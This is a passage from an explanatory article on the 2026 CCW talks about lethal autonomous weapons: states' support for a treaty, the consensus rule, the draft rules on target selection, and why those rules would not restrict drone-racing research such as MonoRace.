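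Austria's delegate replied to this kind of argument at the same meeting, warning that the law itself could be undermined if every country interprets human control in its own way. In the examples of the lorry and the building, a government could describe the operators of both drones as being in control, since each approved something before launch.

Supporters of a treaty can point to large numbers, but the numbers measure different things.

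| Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 76 | Moving to negotiations, by early September 2026 |
| 98 | A binding instrument, or at least openness to negotiating one, in November |
| 163 | A UN resolution on autonomous weapons, on 29 October |

Seventy of the 76 are among the CCW's 128 members and can take part in its decisions. They make up 55 percent of the membership, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty that all the others want. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, as the reluctant ones.

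The supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties went further than the CCW had, but the United States and Russia never joined them. A treaty on autonomous weapons without these two countries could still pressure manufacturers and smaller armies, but it would not bind Russia in Ukraine. Russia's delegate called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

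Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Both views have some merit. The group previously had to formulate "elements of an instrument" and now has to develop the instrument itself, which is progress. But the states that removed safeguards in September will take part again, and any of them can block the result in 2028. Guterres had called for a treaty by 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

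### What the rules would mean for racing research

None of these rules or proposals limits speed, acceleration or agility. The December 2025 draft deals with identifying, selecting and attacking targets, and would limit target types, duration, area and number of attacks. MonoRace's software does not identify, select or attack targets, so it would remain legal to develop and publish even if states adopted the draft as a binding treaty and added the ICRC's ban.

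A weapon's speed is a poor guide to whether a person controls it. A mine is an autonomous weapon in the strict sense and doesn't move, while a piloted FPV drone can fly faster than MonoRace with a person in control throughout. A limit on flight speed would cover racing drones but not slow weapons that select targets without human input.

The early drafts came closest to covering research in a clause that required states to take the prohibitions into account in the "design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. The references to design and development disappeared in September. Even the earlier wording would have applied only to weapons, not to every technology that might go into one. It could have affected a university that helped a defence ministry build software for following people, but hardly one that trains drones to fly through gates.

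Sari's concern about the word "capable" is more relevant. Air University notes that much of the technology for autonomous weapons comes from commercial and university research with civil aims. If an army put a racing policy into a drone that selects its own targets, the policy would become one of the components "operating together" in that weapon, and the army might have to include it in its legal review. The laboratory that published the policy would have no new duties and might never learn that the army had used it.

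Agile flight could make some of the proposed rules easier to follow. Suppose a civilian appears as a drone approaches the lorry at 28 metres per second, and the drone has to miss the lorry by ten metres. If it can accelerate sideways at half a g, it needs two seconds and has to start turning 57 metres away. At two g, it needs one second and 28 metres. Navigation by camera would also help a drone stay within its permitted area when jammers block satellite signals. But the same agility lets a drone turn towards a fleeing person at the last moment, and camera navigation lets it search a building more thoroughly. The flight software is the same in each case, and a treaty that governs only the choice of target and the attack would not cover it.
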